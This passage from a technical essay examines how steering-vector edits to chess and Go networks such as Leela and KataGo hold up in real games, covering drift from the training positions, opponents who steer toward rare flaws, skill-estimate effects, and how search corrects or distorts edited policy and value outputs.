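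Research outside board games provides good evidence that drift does harm. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes it as a recurring problem in self-driving research. A learned driver makes a small mistake, which changes its next input. Because it never learned how to recover, it then moves further from anything done by the expert it was trained to imitate. The paper reports that error on held-out data and performance on the road can then diverge dramatically.

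The evidence for board games is less direct. Li and colleagues trained some networks with a program that guided the search towards necessary defences, then removed the program and tested what the networks had learned. On new examples of familiar patterns, these networks found a defence 17.3 percentage points more often than networks trained without the program. On patterns that differed in structure from the training examples, such as threats in the corner or several threats at once, the gain shrank to 1.3 points. The gain came from training, so the result doesn't prove that a steering vector's effect would fade in the same way. But it shows that a clear gain on held-out positions can nearly disappear on positions of a different kind.

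Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger, lets the learner play, has the expert label the positions it reaches, adds these to the training data, and repeats. They report that it beat earlier methods at driving in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. A steering researcher could use the same idea without training the model. After choosing a vector and strength on one set of positions, the researcher would let the edited player play some games, have an engine evaluate its moves, and choose the strength again with the new positions included. This would catch settings that only work on the original positions, though the researcher would still need to run a match.

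### An opponent who chooses the position

The opponent also influences which positions arise. Suppose an edit creates a flaw that loses half a point when it appears, but it appears in only one of every 10,000 ordinary positions. Over 40 turns, the player loses an average of 0.002 points per game, which is too little to detect in almost any match. If an opponent can bring about the position in half of the games, the average loss rises to 0.25 points per game.

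Kakade and Langford measure this kind of mismatch by how much more often a position occurs in one set of games than in another. Applied to an edit, their reasoning gives

fall in match score ≤ T · r · c.

Here c is the average loss per test position, counting gains as zero, and r is the largest ratio between a position's frequency in the edited player's games and its frequency in the test set. If an opponent makes the harmful positions 50 times as common as they are in the test set, the limit on the damage is 50 times as large. If the test set leaves those positions out, the only limit is the full point for the game.

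The attacks on KataGo are the clearest evidence that rare flaws can decide results. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the unsteered KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024 play at a superhuman level in ordinary games, yet trained attackers beat both. An ordinary engine, however, won't search for an edit's flaws as persistently as these attackers did.

### When early mistakes lead to weaker play

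A bad enough opening can also cause a model that predicts human moves from the game record to continue like a weak player, as Karvonen's results from random starts suggest.

Karvonen suggests that the model works out the board and some candidate moves while separately estimating the players' skill, and that this estimate influences the choice between those moves near the end of the network. In the 16-layer model, probes for the board became accurate by about layer 12, while the skill probe was most accurate at the final layer. Probe accuracy alone can't establish the hypothesis, but it is also consistent with his skill vector working in the later layers.

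An edit could trigger this effect by accident. Suppose it makes the model play a strange but fairly harmless opening move that loses 0.01 points by an engine's evaluation. If the model then plays slightly worse for the rest of the game because it now predicts weaker players' moves, and loses another 0.05, the true advantage of the move is −0.06. The engine evaluates only the board, so it would miss the 0.05. The lemma includes both losses, because Q measures what happens when the model continues from a record that contains the strange move.

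An edit for aggressive play might be especially vulnerable, since an unsuccessful sacrifice looks like a blunder in the game record. No one seems to have tested whether one or two odd moves are enough to cause the problem, and 20 random moves are a much stronger signal. Maia-2 should avoid the problem because its input includes the players' ratings and the current position but not the earlier moves. Leela's input includes several earlier positions, but it was trained on self-play, so it is less likely to treat a bad move as a sign that more will follow.

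### Errors that cost less than they seem to

A game can also be more forgiving than a one-position test, because the effect of an error depends on whether the opponent takes advantage of it. If leaving a knight undefended loses 0.4 points when the opponent captures it, but the opponent notices only one time in four, the average loss is 0.1 points. An edited player can therefore make many mistakes against a weak engine with little effect on its score, but its score would drop much more against a stronger engine.

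The harm from mistakes within a game doesn't simply add up either. A player that has already turned a drawn position into a lost one has almost nothing left to lose from its next blunder. A player with an overwhelming lead can also make mistakes and still win. The lemma accounts for this because each move's advantage depends on the position in which it is played.

Later moves can repair the damage. Ross and colleagues prove that if an expert who took over after any single deviation could limit its cost to u, the total extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is now the learner's error rate on the positions it reaches itself. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the total no longer grows quadratically. In chess, a wasted move in a quiet position is often easy to repair, but a lost queen isn't. Drift is therefore most dangerous when an edit causes errors that even the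 unedited player couldn't have recovered from.

### How search corrects the policy

Search can correct a bad policy choice before the player makes the move. In Sandmann and colleagues' forgotten puzzles, the share in which Leela's engine played the right first move rose steeply with the number of positions searched, which engine developers call nodes:

| Nodes | Right first move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
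| 32 | 78.3% |
| 800 | 97.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% |

Search does so well here partly because the policy network still gives the right move a probability of 15.9% in the median puzzle, so the search soon tries it. Leela's value head then helps, because in 97.0% of these puzzles it predicts a better result after the right move than after the move the policy network ranks first.

Under KataGo's rule from the first section, how soon the search tries a move depends heavily on the move's probability. Suppose an untried move starts with a forecast 0.2 below the favourite's on the scale from −1 to 1, and the favourite has nearly all the remaining probability. The search tries the other move after about 8 lines if its probability is 16%, about 500 if it is 1%, and about 35,000 if it is 0.1%. An edit that drops the best move from first choice to second may therefore hardly affect a player that searches,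 but an edit that nearly eliminates the move could keep the search from trying it within any practical number of lines.

The results also show that improving the policy may add little to a full engine. Steering recovered 71.7% of the held-out forgotten puzzles without search. The unsteered engine reaches a similar rate when it searches between 8 and 32 nodes, although its score counts only the first move and the steering score probably requires the whole solution. Leela normally searches far more positions in a serious game, so it would have solved most of the puzzles that steering recovers without steering.

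Search doesn't always make up for a poor policy. Li and colleagues' Go network, trained without guidance, found the necessary defence in only 0.6% of test positions, even with 32 lines of search per move. Its probabilities were about as spread out as an even choice among 40 moves, so 32 lines weren't enough to try each plausible move once. Leela's network is far stronger and concentrates its probability on fewer moves.

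Search can magnify a small change in the policy. In Gomoku, guided training raised the probability that the network gave to tactical moves from 2.5% to 3.4%. With 32 lines of search, the share of visits to those moves doubled from 5.0% to 10.0%, and the share of correct defences rose from 13.8% to 26.3%. Training also changed the value head, so the change in the policy may not explain all of the improvement. In Go, search did not magnify the change, since tactical moves received a share of visits almost equal to the probability the network gave them.

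A researcher can't work out an edit's effect in a full engine from its effect on the network alone. During training, Braun tested his network in short matches that used only the policy and in others that used 64 searches per move. The policy-only matches measured the network's immediate choices, while the others measured how useful its policy and value outputs were together.

### When the edit also changes the forecasts

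Search relies on accurate value forecasts to correct for an edit. If the edit changes only the policy, the search starts with the wrong moves, but each new visit adds evidence from the unedited value head. An edit that changes the forecasts makes that evidence wrong.

For example, suppose the correct forecast is 0.30 for a safe move and 0.20 for an attacking move. An edit adds 0.15 to the forecast of every position in which the enemy king is exposed, which includes every position the search reaches after the attacking move. The attacking move's average rises to 0.35 and stays there whether the search visits it 10 times or 10,000. More search makes the player favor the wrong move more strongly. Only lines that reach the end of the game avoid the error, because the rules decide their result instead of the value head. An edit that raised all forecasts equally would not cause this mistake, since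 the order of the moves would stay the same.

Leela's results fit this explanation. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's training search favoured the right move in all but 49 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, typically stopping after about 860 visits. In most of those 49, the value head rated the position after the solution as lost, although Stockfish confirmed that it was winning. The search therefore gave the move few visits.

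The published steering results cover only the moves chosen by Leela's policy. They don't show how the vector affects the forecasts from the value head, which shares the steered layers. The search experiments don't show this either, because Sandmann and colleagues kept the full network's value head throughout. The engine's strong recovery is evidence that search can correct policy errors, but not that it would correct a steering vector's side effects.

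A vector that stays on during search can also distort the opponent's predicted replies, because the search uses the same network for both sides and Leela evaluates each position from the viewpoint of the side to move. A vector that makes Leela give less weight to threats would therefore also make the predicted opponent give less weight to Leela's threats. The search would then be slow to consider the best defence, so attacks could look better than they are. This is an inference from how the search works.

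A researcher could avoid both problems by running the network twice, once with the edit to get the policy for the actual position on the board, and once without it for everything else. Li and colleagues' guidance program similarly changed only the move probabilities at the start of the search and did not affect the value head. Comparing a player that runs the network twice with one that always applies the vector, at several search budgets, would show whether the edit affects games through the moves it suggests or by distorting the search's forecasts.
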